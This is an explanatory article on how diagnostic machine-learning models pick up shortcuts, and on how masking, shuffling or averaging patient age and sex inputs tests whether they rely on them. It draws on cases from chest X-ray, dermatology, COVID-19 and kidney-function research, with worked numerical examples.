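# Testing whether diagnostic models rely on age and sex by masking those inputs

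## How diagnostic models learn shortcuts, and how age and sex reach them

A diagnostic model is a computer program that takes data about a patient, such as an X-ray, a heart recording or blood test results, and returns a score for how likely the patient is to have a disease. Developers build most of these programs by collecting thousands of past cases with known diagnoses and using machine learning to adjust the program until its scores fit those diagnoses. Many diseases are much more common in older people or in one sex, so a program whose score mostly tracks the patient's age can do fairly well without detecting any sign of illness. Researchers often check for this by hiding age and sex from the model and seeing whether its performance drops.

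Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. On new patients from the same two places, the network reached a high AUROC of 0.931. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH ones. When the team scored each X-ray only by its hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the image, the AUROC was still 0.861.

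The same network scored much lower when tested within a single hospital, where identifying the hospital doesn't help. It scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. On X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana, it scored 0.815.

The network's inputs did not include the hospital an X-ray came from, but the image itself contained that information. A second network, trained only to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was the small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view to mark left or right, which differed between sites. Much of the rest of the image also contained clues. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

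A **shortcut** is a pattern that predicts the label (the diagnosis attached to a case) in the available data but is not a sign of the disease, and that may fail in other patients or places. The look of a Mount Sinai X-ray is a shortcut for predicting the label "pneumonia". A **spurious correlation** is the statistical link that makes a shortcut work, here the link between a style of marker and pneumonia. A **confounder** is a factor linked to both the input and the diagnosis that can create or inflate the association between them. The hospital is the confounder here because it determines which marker appears in the corner and is also associated with how many patients have a pneumonia label.

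The reasons for the large difference in rates are less clear. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to be moved to the radiology department, which would raise the true rate. The labelling there was also looser, since reports that only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility counted as positive. The average patient was 63 at Mount Sinai and 47 at NIH, so age was also confounded with hospital. Zech and colleagues concede that they could not fully determine which factors led to the bias.

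### Why training favours any pattern that predicts

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". To train one, developers first split the patients into groups. Zech's team used 70% for training, 10% for tuning choices such as when to stop training, and 20% for the final test. Their network had about seven million adjustable numbers. Training repeats three steps many thousands of times: the network produces a probability for each training image, a formula called the loss measures how wrong the probabilities are, and the procedure nudges every number in the direction that reduces the loss.

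The usual loss is cross-entropy. If the model gives a patient a probability *p* of being ill, the loss is −log *p* if the patient is ill and −log(1 − *p*) if the patient is healthy. The loss is therefore almost zero when the model is confident and right, but large when it is confident and wrong.

The hospital counts from the pneumonia study show how much a shortcut can lower the loss in this formula. About 10.3% of the pooled X-rays carry a pneumonia label. A rule that gives every patient a probability of 10.3% has an average loss of 0.33 (using natural logarithms). A rule that gives Mount Sinai patients 34.2% and NIH patients 1.2% has an average loss of 0.22, which is a third lower, even though it uses only the hospital and nothing about the patient's lungs. The formula has no term for whether a pattern is medical, so training will keep any pattern that lowers the loss, and it tends to find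 easy patterns first.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, gathered cases like this from across the field and argued that they were all symptoms of one problem. In their toy example, a network is trained to distinguish stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network scores very well on new pictures with the same layout but drops to random guessing when the shapes appear elsewhere. It had learned position instead of shape, since either was enough to classify the training pictures correctly.

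The toy example also shows why an ordinary test set doesn't reveal shortcuts. Developers make the test set from a random part of the same data, so every shortcut in the training data is also in the test data. Geirhos and colleagues add that collecting more data rarely helps, since data gathered in the same way contains the same regularities. They also point out that training with cross-entropy tends to make a network stop learning once it has found one simple predictor. Once a network has learned to use the metal token, learning the subtler shadows in the lung reduces its loss by less.

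Zech's team tested this idea by assembling several training collections of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every collection 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the division of those cases between the two hospitals varied. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the model scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. The score at the training hospitals rose because the hospital had become a better predictor of pneumonia. The fall in Indiana is less certain, because that set had only 39 pneumonia cases and the margins of error on 0.732 and 0.641 overlap. The gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

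### What AUROC counts

Nearly every study of this kind reports AUROC, so we will calculate one by hand for five invented patients, two ill and three healthy.

| Patient | Has the disease? | Model's score | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.9 | 81 |
| B | Yes | 0.4 | 67 |
| C | No | 0.6 | 70 |
| D | No | 0.3 | 45 |
| E | No | 0.1 | 30 |

Pairing each ill patient (A and B) with each healthy one (C, D and E) makes six pairs. A outscores C, D and E, while B outscores D and E but loses to C. The ill patient scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. (A tie counts as half a win.) Ranking the five people by age alone gives the same order as the model, A, C, B, D, E, and therefore the same AUROC. We can't tell from the AUROC alone whether the model detected disease or age.

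Counting pairs also explains how a rule that ignores the image could reach 0.861 in the pneumonia study. In the pooled data, about 73% of pairs contain an ill Mount Sinai patient and a healthy NIH patient, and a rule that always ranks Mount Sinai higher gets all of these right. In another 25%, both patients come from the same hospital, so the rule gives them the same score and the pair counts as half correct. The total is 73% plus half of 25%, or roughly 86%.

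AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If everyone's score rises by the same amount, the AUROC does not change, even though the model may now classify many more healthy people as ill at the clinic's cut-off.

### Drains, ink, rulers and a pandemic

Over a few years, researchers found other shortcuts in medical models besides hospital of origin, and each adds something relevant to age and sex.

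A pneumothorax is air that has leaked into the space around a lung and can make it collapse. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that shows up plainly on an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, had a radiologist review the mistakes of a well-known type of chest X-ray model, who noticed that the missed cases very often had no drain. The model's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Since 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected the easier cases. The model did worse on the patients for whom a missed diagnosis is more dangerous, because those with a drain have already been diagnosed and treated, while an untreated pneumothorax can kill. Testing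 at another hospital might not expose the problem, because other hospitals use drains too.

The drain shortcut also involves sex. Earlier studies had found that chest X-ray models performed differently for men and women, even after training on equal numbers of each, and no one could say why. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, found that in CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, 23.0% of men without a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women. Their model's AUROC differed significantly between the sexes in the natural mix of patients, but not after they evened out the share of drains. They conclude that drains account for most of the gap. A non-significant result on a fairly small annotated set (972 X-rays) does not prove that the gap has gone, but the explanation is a good one. It implies that a model can treat men and women differently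 without using sex at all, in which case hiding sex from the model would not remove the difference.

The clearest experiment comes from skin cancer, where researchers could add and remove the shortcut. Dermatologists often mark suspicious moles with violet surgical ink. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a model approved for the European market on photographs of the same 130 moles, 107 benign and 23 melanomas, with and without ink. Without ink, the model's specificity, the share of benign moles it correctly called benign, was 84.1%. With ink, specificity fell to 45.8%, and false alarms rose from 17 to 58. When the team cropped the marked photographs to the mole itself, specificity rose to 97.2%. The likely cause, which the team could only suggest, is that many melanomas in the training images had ink around them.

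The AUROC in that experiment fell only from 0.969 to 0.922. Ink raised the scores of both benign moles and melanomas, so their ranking stayed mostly the same, but false alarms more than tripled. Anyone who removes an input and reports only the AUROC can miss an effect this large.

The small measuring scales that some cameras print on images had a worse effect. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Kommoss and colleagues laid six different scales over images of the same 130 moles. Four of the six cut the model's specificity from 87.9% to between 0% and 43.9%. A specificity of 0% means that the model called every benign mole a melanoma. The other two scales caused no significant drop, so a test using only one of those would have missed the problem.

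During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers rushed to build models that diagnose the disease from chest images. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020), a systematic review, started from 2,212 studies, kept 61 after quality screening, and found no model of potential clinical use among them. Much of the problem was where the images came from. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, point out that many developers took all their positive images from one source and all their negatives from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then predicts the diagnosis perfectly.

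DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt such a model and tested it on images from elsewhere, where it lost half of its predictive performance. When they swapped the left/right markers between a positive and a negative image, the model's odds of COVID-19 for the negative patient rose about a millionfold, far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. A second dataset, with positive and negative images from one region of Spain, was supposed to contain fewer shortcuts. Models trained on it still performed much better on images from the same dataset than on images from elsewhere.

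In some of these collections, the sources differed in their patients' ages. According to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, a study from Lombardy, most of the published COVID-19 papers had drawn their non-COVID images from a public database of children aged one to five. If the COVID-19 images come from adults, a model can separate the two groups by telling children from adults. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that networks could still tell the sources apart after the team removed the age mismatch and cropped the images to the lungs. Removing age as a shortcut therefore still leaves a model with signals other than the disease, and it may learn the next easiest one.

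Newer models also have hidden failures. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that in models that take an image together with text, good average accuracy hid a collapse on particular findings. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that the standard check, splitting results by recorded patient categories, can't detect failures caused by image features that no one recorded. This limitation applies to any audit by age and sex.

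### Two ways in for age and sex

Unlike a metal token or a ruler, age and sex can be medically informative. They also reach a model by two routes, and a masking test addresses only one of them.

In the first route, someone gives the model the patient's age and sex explicitly. Facts supplied this way are called demographic inputs. Chen, Sheu and Chuang (2025), in *General Demographic Foundation Models for Enhancing Predictive Performance Across Diseases and Populations*, compare several ways of supplying them to models that work on health records. The simplest uses two fields in a table, with sex as 0 or 1 and age as a number (they use the logarithm of age plus one). Another turns age into a series of sine and cosine values, a method borrowed from language models, where such values mark a word's position in a sentence. A third writes the facts as text, such as "Male, 75 years old", and passes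 this through a language model.

Models that process sequences split their input into **tokens**, which are units such as a word or a code for "female" (unrelated to the metal tokens on X-rays). In a health-record model, the sequence may list a patient's diagnoses, drugs and test results, with sex and age as separate tokens or blended into the others. In a model that takes an image along with text, age and sex may appear in a caption or in the doctor's typed question.

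How much a model relies on age and sex varies widely with the disease and the dataset. Chen and colleagues measured how much each field contributed to the splits in a decision-tree model before they added their own method. Age accounted for about 85% of the total in an osteoporosis dataset, but under 2% in a pneumonia dataset, where it ranked nineteenth of 52 fields. Sex contributed little in any of the datasets they tried.

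In the second route, the model infers age or sex from a **proxy**, another input that carries information about them even when neither is stated, such as bone density in an X-ray. Voices differ in pitch between men and women and change with age. Haemoglobin and creatinine, two routine blood measurements, are higher on average in men. A doctor's note that never states the patient's sex may still contain "she", "prostate" or "postmenopausal". Some proxies are invisible to people. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) notes that neural networks can tell sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally can't do so reliably.

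Deleting a field can leave the same information available elsewhere in the data, as a case from outside medicine shows. Amazon built a tool to rate job applicants from their résumés, and it learned from past decisions to prefer men. Geirhos and colleagues recount that removing the applicants' names would not have helped, because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the name of an all-women college. A patient's record contains far more such clues than a résumé. If "female, 78" is deleted from the table, for example, the chest X-ray still shows a woman of about that age.

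Testing a model at another hospital can also miss a shortcut based on inferred sex. A model that relies on one hospital's metal markers will do worse at a hospital where those markers don't help predict the disease, so testing it there exposes the shortcut. But in their COVID-19 work, DeGrave and colleagues found that networks that infer sex from an X-ray keep working at new hospitals. If a disease is more common in men at both hospitals, a model that uses sex as a shortcut will still score well at the second, and the test won't reveal the problem.

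### Encoding and reliance

A model can encode a patient's age or sex without relying on it for the diagnosis. **Encoding** means that age or sex can be read out of the model's internal representation, which is the list of numbers it computes from the patient's data before it produces a diagnosis. **Reliance** means that the diagnosis changes when the information about age or sex changes.

A model can encode a patient's sex without using it to compute its score. Suppose the last step of a pneumonia model receives two numbers from the earlier steps, one for how cloudy the lungs are and one for the patient's sex, and computes its score as 3 × cloudiness + 0 × sex. The internal numbers include the patient's sex, but it has no effect on the score. If the 0 were changed to a 2, the internal numbers would stay the same, but the score would depend on sex. A test that looks only at the internal numbers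 would therefore give the same result for both models.

Some researchers treat a model's encoding of age or sex as evidence that it uses them in diagnosis. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) trained models to detect findings in chest X-rays and brain scans, froze them, and replaced the last layer with a new one trained to predict the patient's age, sex or (for the X-rays) race. When this worked, they took it as a sign that the model had used demographic features as shortcuts in its diagnoses. That inference goes too far, because the new layer could use information to which the old one may have given no weight. The experiment therefore measures only what the model encodes. Achara and colleagues cite earlier tests on clinical tasks in which models often encoded age or sex, but this did not always lead to unfair predictions.

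To show that a model relies on age or sex, a tester must change that information, keep everything else the same, and check whether the diagnosis changes. This is easy when age or sex is a table field or a token, because the tester can edit the entry. Sex can't be edited this way in a chest X-ray, because the information is spread through the whole image along with the signs of disease.

A masking test replaces the stated age or sex with a blank or neutral value and measures how much the model's performance falls. It can show that the model relies on the stated values, but it doesn't remove any proxies for age or sex in the scan, recording or note.

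## Deciding when using age or sex is a fault

If hiding age from a model lowers its AUROC from 0.92 to 0.87, the drop could equally mean that the model uses age as a shortcut or that it has learned the well-known fact that older people get the disease more often. Before running the test, testers therefore have to decide what part age should play in the diagnosis, because afterwards it is too easy to pick the explanation that suits their opinion of the model.

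Age can be a strong risk factor for a disease, but it is never a sign of the disease in the way that a shadow on the lung is. Whether relying on age is a fault depends mostly on why it predicts the label in the training data and whether that link will hold in the patients the model is later used on.

### Why age predicts the label

*No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) sorts the possible reasons with causal diagrams, where an arrow from one thing to another means that the first causes the second. In the basic diagram, the disease causes signs in the scan (disease → signs) and a diagnosis in the record (disease → label), while age causes its own marks, such as thinner bone (age → marks). With only these three arrows, age carries no information about the disease and a well-trained model has no reason to use it, but adding a fourth arrow changes that.

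Age may raise the risk of the disease (age → disease), as in Jones and colleagues' example of Alzheimer's disease and brain scans. Older people will still be at higher risk when the model is used in the clinic, so preventing the model from using age would make it worse. If the scan doesn't show age clearly enough, Jones and colleagues suggest adding the patient's age as an input.

Age may instead affect only who got into the dataset (age → recruitment ← disease). Suppose a team takes its ill patients from a geriatric ward and its healthy volunteers from a university. Older people in this dataset will be ill far more often than younger people, even if age has no effect on the disease, and the link will disappear in an ordinary clinic. The COVID-19 models whose comparison images came from small children had this problem. The link appears only if recruitment depends on both age and illness,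 so a study that recruits too many older people, ill and healthy alike, doesn't create it.

Age may also change how the disease looks (age → signs ← disease). The same amount of brain shrinkage can be ordinary at 85 and worrying at 50, so a model without the patient's age can misread it. Jones and colleagues give the example of breast cancer, which looks different in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density. They add that in such cases a gap in performance between groups is weak evidence of bias, since the disease may be harder to see in one group.

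Doctors, or the software that turns their reports into labels, may also apply different standards to different groups (age → label). Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, simulated this by relabelling a quarter of the ill patients in one group as healthy, training models on the result and testing them on correct labels. They found that accuracy for the mislabelled group fell when the images gave strong clues to a patient's group, but did not fall significantly when the clues were weak. So if the training labels underdiagnose older patients, a model that can tell older patients from younger ones can learn to do the same.

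We can't tell from the dataset alone which diagram is right. Jones and colleagues give pairs of examples, one acceptable and one unacceptable, that would produce the same data, so we need outside knowledge of the disease and the clinic to tell them apart. Their rule of thumb, which they admit is simplistic, is that a model should not rely on a link that would disappear if the model were used somewhere free of the suspected bias.

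### A model that learned the wrong base rate

The base rate is the share of a group that has the disease. In an invented hospital with equal numbers of older and younger patients, 30% of the older and 5% of the younger are ill. X-rays show a dense shadow, a faint shadow or no shadow. Among ill patients of any age, 45% have a dense shadow, 45% a faint one and 10% none. Among healthy patients, the figures are 5%, 15% and 80%. So a dense shadow is nine times as common in the ill as in the healthy, and a faint one three times as common.

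A model that fits these data well will, in effect, multiply the base-rate odds by that ratio. For an older patient, the odds start at 30:70, and a faint shadow triples them to 90:70, a probability of 56%. For a younger patient, the same shadow raises the odds from 5:95 to 15:95, a probability of 14%.

Now a clinic buys the model, and at this clinic 10% of both age groups are ill.

| X-ray | Model's score, older patient | Model's score, younger patient | True risk at the clinic, any age |
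|---|---|---|---|
| Dense shadow | 79% | 32% | 50% |
| Faint shadow | 56% | 14% | 25% |
| Clear | 5% | 1% | 1% |

Suppose the clinic calls back everyone who scores 40% or more. If it knew the true risks, it would call back the patients with dense shadows, 45 ill and 45 healthy per thousand in each age group. With the model's scores, it calls back every older patient with any shadow, 90 ill and 180 healthy per thousand, which is 135 extra false alarms. It finds more of the ill older patients, but only by calling back people whose true risk is 25%. It calls back no younger patients, so it misses all 100 ill ones per thousand, including the 45 with dense shadows.

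This is almost invisible in the AUROC. At the original hospital, the model scores 0.92 with age and 0.87 when it ranks patients by the X-ray alone, the same fall as in the opening example. At the clinic, it scores 0.86 with age and 0.87 without. A masking test at the hospital would show the same drop whether older people there were truly at higher risk or the hospital had recruited its patients oddly.

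Hiding age can also harm patients. Suppose another clinic's base rates really are 30% for older patients and 5% for younger ones, but its model uses only the average of 17.5%. The model gives everyone with a faint shadow a risk of 39%, just under the cut-off. Of every thousand older patients, the clinic would send home 135 ill people with faint shadows, though the true risk for older patients with faint shadows is 56%.

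### Is the reliance itself objectionable?

Some researchers regard any reliance on a demographic attribute as suspect. They worry that two patients with similar bodies and similar disease could get different predictions because they belong to different groups, as Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) describe in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* One formal criterion, counterfactual fairness, requires that a patient's score stay the same if only the attribute changed. The worry is well founded, since medical records contain the results of past unequal treatment, and a model trained on them can repeat it. A doctor may also count age twice, by raising the estimated risk for an 80-year-old without knowing that the model's score already includes the same adjustment.

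Clinicians tend to find a blanket objection to using age and sex odd. In *Towards Clinical AI Fairness*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2023) argue that age and sex are often too relevant to diagnosis and treatment to hide, and that leaving out a variable known to matter can itself cause bias and distrust. They also doubt the counterfactual test, because changing a woman's recorded sex to male while leaving her other measurements alone creates what they call a "phantom", a patient whose body may not correspond to any real man's. That is a good reason not to treat every change in the model's score as unfair, but the swap still shows whether the model uses recorded sex, which is a narrower question than whether that use is unfair.

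Jones and Glocker make a mathematical case for using age and sex. They prove that removing group information from a model's internal representation can't be both effective and harmless if the patients at test time resemble those in training. If the information was helping, removing it reduces accuracy, unless its predictive power was spurious and will disappear where the model is used. The proof assumes idealised models with unlimited data, so a real model may sometimes lose no accuracy. On this view, reliance on age or sex is acceptable when it improves care for the patients the model will serve.

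Petersen and colleagues argue that forcing a model to ignore demographics doesn't guarantee equal treatment. They examine methods that make the model's internal numbers follow the same distribution in every group, so that no one can infer the group from them. The final scores then also follow the same distribution, so the model must flag the same share of each group. For breast cancer, that would mean flagging equal shares of men and women. They cite a proof that the two groups' error rates must then add up to at least the difference in their base rates. If the base rates are 30% in older patients and 5% in younger ones, the error rates must total at least 25 percentage points. A model that flags 5% of everyone misses the disease in at least 25 of every hundred older patients, while one that flags 30% of everyone raises at least 25 false alarms per hundred younger ones.

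The method can also require the model to treat similar patients differently. Suppose older patients tend to have more severe disease when they are scanned. To make the two groups' internal numbers match, the model has to give a severe case in an older patient the same numbers as a milder case in a younger one. The model still treats patients unequally, but at an earlier step.

Matching the groups' scores separately among the ill and among the healthy avoids the base-rate problem, but the scores then generally can't be accurate probabilities in both groups. Requiring the prediction to stay the same when only sex changes is difficult to apply to X-rays, because someone has to decide what changes with sex, which could include torso shape, organ size, tissue distribution and how the disease appears. Petersen and colleagues conclude that removing demographic information from the representation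 is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness, and recommend checking performance in each group instead.

I find this convincing against strict versions of the remedy, the ones they analyse. They accept that gentler methods, which only discourage a model from encoding more about a patient's group than it needs, may prove useful. Their argument isn't an objection to masking tests, since we can test whether a model relies on age without committing to removing it.

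### An average gain can hide who loses

If improved care is the standard, the improvement has to be checked for each group. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, propose two conditions for what they call fair use of group attributes. First, every group should do at least as well with a model that receives the attributes as with one trained without them. Second, every group should do at least as well when its members state their true group as when they state another. Checking both conditions requires training only one extra model.

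Their main example is a model that screens 1,152 patients for sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Adding age and sex cut the overall error rate on the training data from 20.4% to 19.4%. The error rate fell most for women under 30, from 38.1% to 26.8%, but rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30.

These groups are small. The rise among older women is about three people out of 123, and the rise among young men is one or two out of 49. The broader results are more persuasive. On four of six clinical datasets, the standard approach (a logistic regression with separate entries for age group and sex) left at least one group with a statistically significant violation in error rate. On held-out apnea patients, it raised the overall error by one percentage point, and no group gained.

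Suriyakumar and colleagues show how this can happen with an invented dataset in which all the young men and older women are ill, and all the young women and older men are healthy. A simple model can only add points for being young and points for being female, so to catch the young men and older women, it has to treat either one as enough for a positive result. The 24 young women get points for both, and the model wrongly classifies all of them as ill. Total errors still fall from 50 to 24, so a developer who looks only at the total will see an improvement. Training a separate model for each group can solve this, but it leaves each model with less data, and no method the team tried worked everywhere. Their simplest repair is to use the model trained without age and sex for any group that does worse when they are included.

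Later work suggests that the available data are often too limited for this check. Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, derive a lower limit on the error rate of any test of these group gains, given the group sizes, the number of attributes and the size of the gain. Each extra yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups and so shrinks them. In some real datasets, they found that no test could reliably show whether every group benefited. This doesn't refute Suriyakumar and colleagues, but a study that finds no harmed group may have had too little data to detect one.

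### The 2021 kidney equation

Doctors have had to make this kind of decision about the formulas laboratories routinely use to estimate glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the speed at which the kidneys filter blood. Measuring GFR directly requires infusing a chemical and tracking how fast the body clears it, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that comes largely from muscle. A muscular person has more creatinine at the same level of kidney function. According to *The Glomerular Filtration Rate*, the formulas use age, sex and race as proxies for muscle mass.

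The equation commonly used from 2009 raised the estimate of kidney function for Black patients by 15.9%. In September 2021, a joint task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a new version that drops race but keeps age and sex. Age and sex still affect the estimate a great deal. At a creatinine level of 1.0 milligrams per decilitre, the new equation gives about 86 for a man of 60 and about 64 for a woman of 60. It gives 57 for a woman of 80, which is below the usual cut-off of 60 for chronic kidney disease, so she could get a diagnosis that the younger woman would not, even though their blood test results are identical.

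A common justification for the different treatment appears in *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*, which calls age and sex biological variables and race a sociopolitical one. Accuracy alone would not have settled the matter this way. The developers compared the options with direct measurements in 4,050 people. The old equation overestimated GFR by a median of 3.7 units in Black participants and 0.5 in everyone else. Simply leaving out the race adjustment made the estimates for Black participants 7.1 units too low. Refitting the whole equation without race, which produced the 2021 version, made them 3.6 too low for Black participants and 3.9 too high for everyone else. (Blanking an input in a finished formula and rebuilding the formula without it can give quite different results, and the same is true of masking tests.)

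Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, objects that the old equation, which included race, led to the same treatment recommendations for Black and non-Black patients with the same measured GFR, which is arguably what fairness requires. Williams cites a projection that the new equation would remove the diagnosis of chronic kidney disease from 5.51 million non-Black adults. Supporters of the change accept some error in order to stop sorting patients by a social category that groups very different people together.

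Measuring cystatin C, another substance in the blood that laboratories can use to estimate GFR, makes much of the dispute unnecessary. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* reports that race made no difference to the accuracy of equations based on cystatin C. In the developers' comparison, a race-free equation using both substances was only 0.1 units too low for Black participants and 2.9 too high for others. More generally, Liu and colleagues recommend replacing a demographic stand-in with the underlying factor wherever that factor can be measured.

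### Four claims to keep apart

Arguments about a model's reliance on age can involve any of four claims, and evidence for one does not establish the others. The invented hospital's model illustrates each claim.

- The model uses the stated age. Changing the entry from "younger" to "older" for a patient with a faint shadow raises the score from 14% to 56%.
- The stated age adds information that nothing else supplies. A new model trained without it reaches only 0.87 instead of 0.92. If the bones in the X-ray had revealed each patient's age, the new model might have reached 0.92 as well, even though the original model used the entry heavily.
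- Performance depends on age by some route. This would be true of a model that worked out age from the bones, although no one had typed an age in.
- The dependence does harm. At the clinic where both base rates are 10%, the model misses every ill younger patient. At a clinic with the hospital's own base rates, the same model relies on age just as much and gives both groups the right risks.

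## Ways of removing age and sex from the input

The first two of these claims need different tests. Testers check whether a finished model uses the stated age by changing the age entry and leaving the model as it is (a **frozen-model test**). They check whether the stated age adds information that the other inputs lack by training a second model without it and comparing the two (a **retrained test**). Papers call both tests "ablation", the general word for removing part of a system or its input to see what it contributed, so readers need to check which test a paper ran.

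Let *f* be the trained model, *a* a patient's stated age and sex, *x* all the other inputs, and *M* a measure of performance on the test patients, such as AUROC. The change in performance is then:

- Frozen-model test: Δ = *M*[*f*(*a*, *x*)] − *M*[*f*(*a*′, *x*)], where *a*′ is whatever the tester enters in place of the true values.
- Retrained test: Δ = *M*[*f*(*a*, *x*)] − *M*[*g*(*x*)], where *g* is a new model trained on the same patients without age and sex.

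Choosing *a*′ is the hardest part of a frozen-model test, because a model that takes age as an input usually needs some value for it. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) classifies more than twenty methods of explaining models by how they remove an input. These methods use zeros, default values, several kinds of averaging, separately trained models, or models trained with inputs missing.

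### Blanks and typical values

The simplest replacement is a code for "unknown". The tester runs the model on the test patients as usual, runs it again with every age and sex replaced by the code, and subtracts one set of scores from the other. This works well if the code appeared often in the training data and the model learned that it carries no information. However, the code can carry information if some kinds of patients had it more often than others. If most patients of unknown sex were unconscious when they arrived, for example, the model may have learned to associate "unknown" with severe illness.

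The meaning of a blank also depends on how the developers turned the field into numbers. Sex usually becomes a set of columns, one per category, with a 1 in the column that applies, so zeros in every column can mean "no answer". Age has no spare number to mean "no answer", and developers often rescale it so that the average age in the training data becomes 0. A tester who then enters 0 to blank age gives every patient that average age.

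Testers can also enter a typical value on purpose. In *BASED-XAI*, a study of ablation on tabular data, Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues (2022) replace numbers with the median and categories with the most common one. They insist that the replacement be a category that exists. If sex is stored as separate female and male columns, averaging each column in a hospital where 55% of patients are women would produce a patient who is 0.55 female and 0.45 male, a combination the model has never seen.

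If the tester enters the same age for everybody, the stated age can no longer rank one patient above another, but the choice of value still matters. In the invented hospital from the previous section, the AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.87 whether the tester enters everyone as older or everyone as younger. At the 40% cut-off, the hospital calls back 20.5% of patients when the model is given their true ages, 32% when all are entered as older, and none when all are entered as younger. A tester who reports error rates should try several values.

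### Shuffling values between patients

Shuffling keeps the mix of ages realistic. The tester randomly reassigns the ages among the patients, so that most receive someone else's age, and then measures how much worse the model does. This method is called permutation importance, and the statistician Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests (models that average many decision trees). To test age and sex together, the tester shuffles each patient's age and sex as a pair.

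Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned this into a definition for any model:

Model reliance = (average loss with switched values) ÷ (average loss with true values)

A ratio of 1 means the model does no worse with other people's ages, and a ratio of 2 means its loss doubles. The difference between the two losses can be used instead of the ratio. In the invented hospital, switching ages raises the cross-entropy loss from 0.255 to 0.345, a ratio of about 1.35. The result of a single shuffle depends partly on chance, so Fisher and colleagues pair every patient's record with every other patient's age and average the results. This requires 999,000 scores for 1,000 patients. When that is too many, they split the patients into two halves and exchange ages between the halves.

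Shuffling removes information and also gives the model false information, which is why the AUROC in the invented hospital falls to 0.86, slightly below the 0.87 with the X-ray alone.

More seriously, shuffled records can describe patients who could not exist. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that receives both sex and pregnancy status. If a tester shuffles pregnancy status, the model has to score pregnant men as often as pregnant women. Shuffling sex does the same, and shuffling age produces records of 85-year-olds with the bones of a 30-year-old. The training data contained no such patients, so the model's scores for them are unreliable, and the tester counts the resulting errors as evidence that the model relies on the shuffled input.

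Hooker and Mentch show how this happens in a simulation. The outcome depends on only one input, but a second, irrelevant input has a correlation of 0.9 with it. On a graph of the two inputs, the training cases lie near the diagonal, while the shuffled cases fill the whole square. In the corners without training cases, each decision tree predicts the average of training cases that may be far away. The predictions there change with the irrelevant input, so shuffling makes that input look important.

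In a larger simulation with ten inputs, five had the same true effect, and two of those five were correlated. Shuffling ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above an input with a larger true effect. This happened with random forests and neural networks but not with linear models, which extrapolate in straight lines and were the correct type of model for this simulation. Age is correlated with much of a medical record, so the drop in performance after shuffling it can overstate how much a flexible model relies on age.

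One remedy is to shuffle ages only among patients whose other inputs are similar, so that a frail patient with thin bones gets the age of another such patient. This measures only how much the model uses the part of age that the other inputs don't reveal. It also requires a good estimate of how likely each age is given the other inputs, which Hooker and Mentch could calculate exactly only because they had simulated the data.

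### Averaging over plausible values

Instead of giving each patient one wrong age, a tester can enter every plausible age in turn and average the scores:

Averaged score = Σ *q*(*a*) × *f*(*a*, *x*)

Here *q*(*a*) is the weight given to each combination of age and sex, and the weights add up to 1. The tester then calculates the AUROC from the averaged scores. Entering a fixed value is the special case where one combination gets all the weight, as Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) note in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*.

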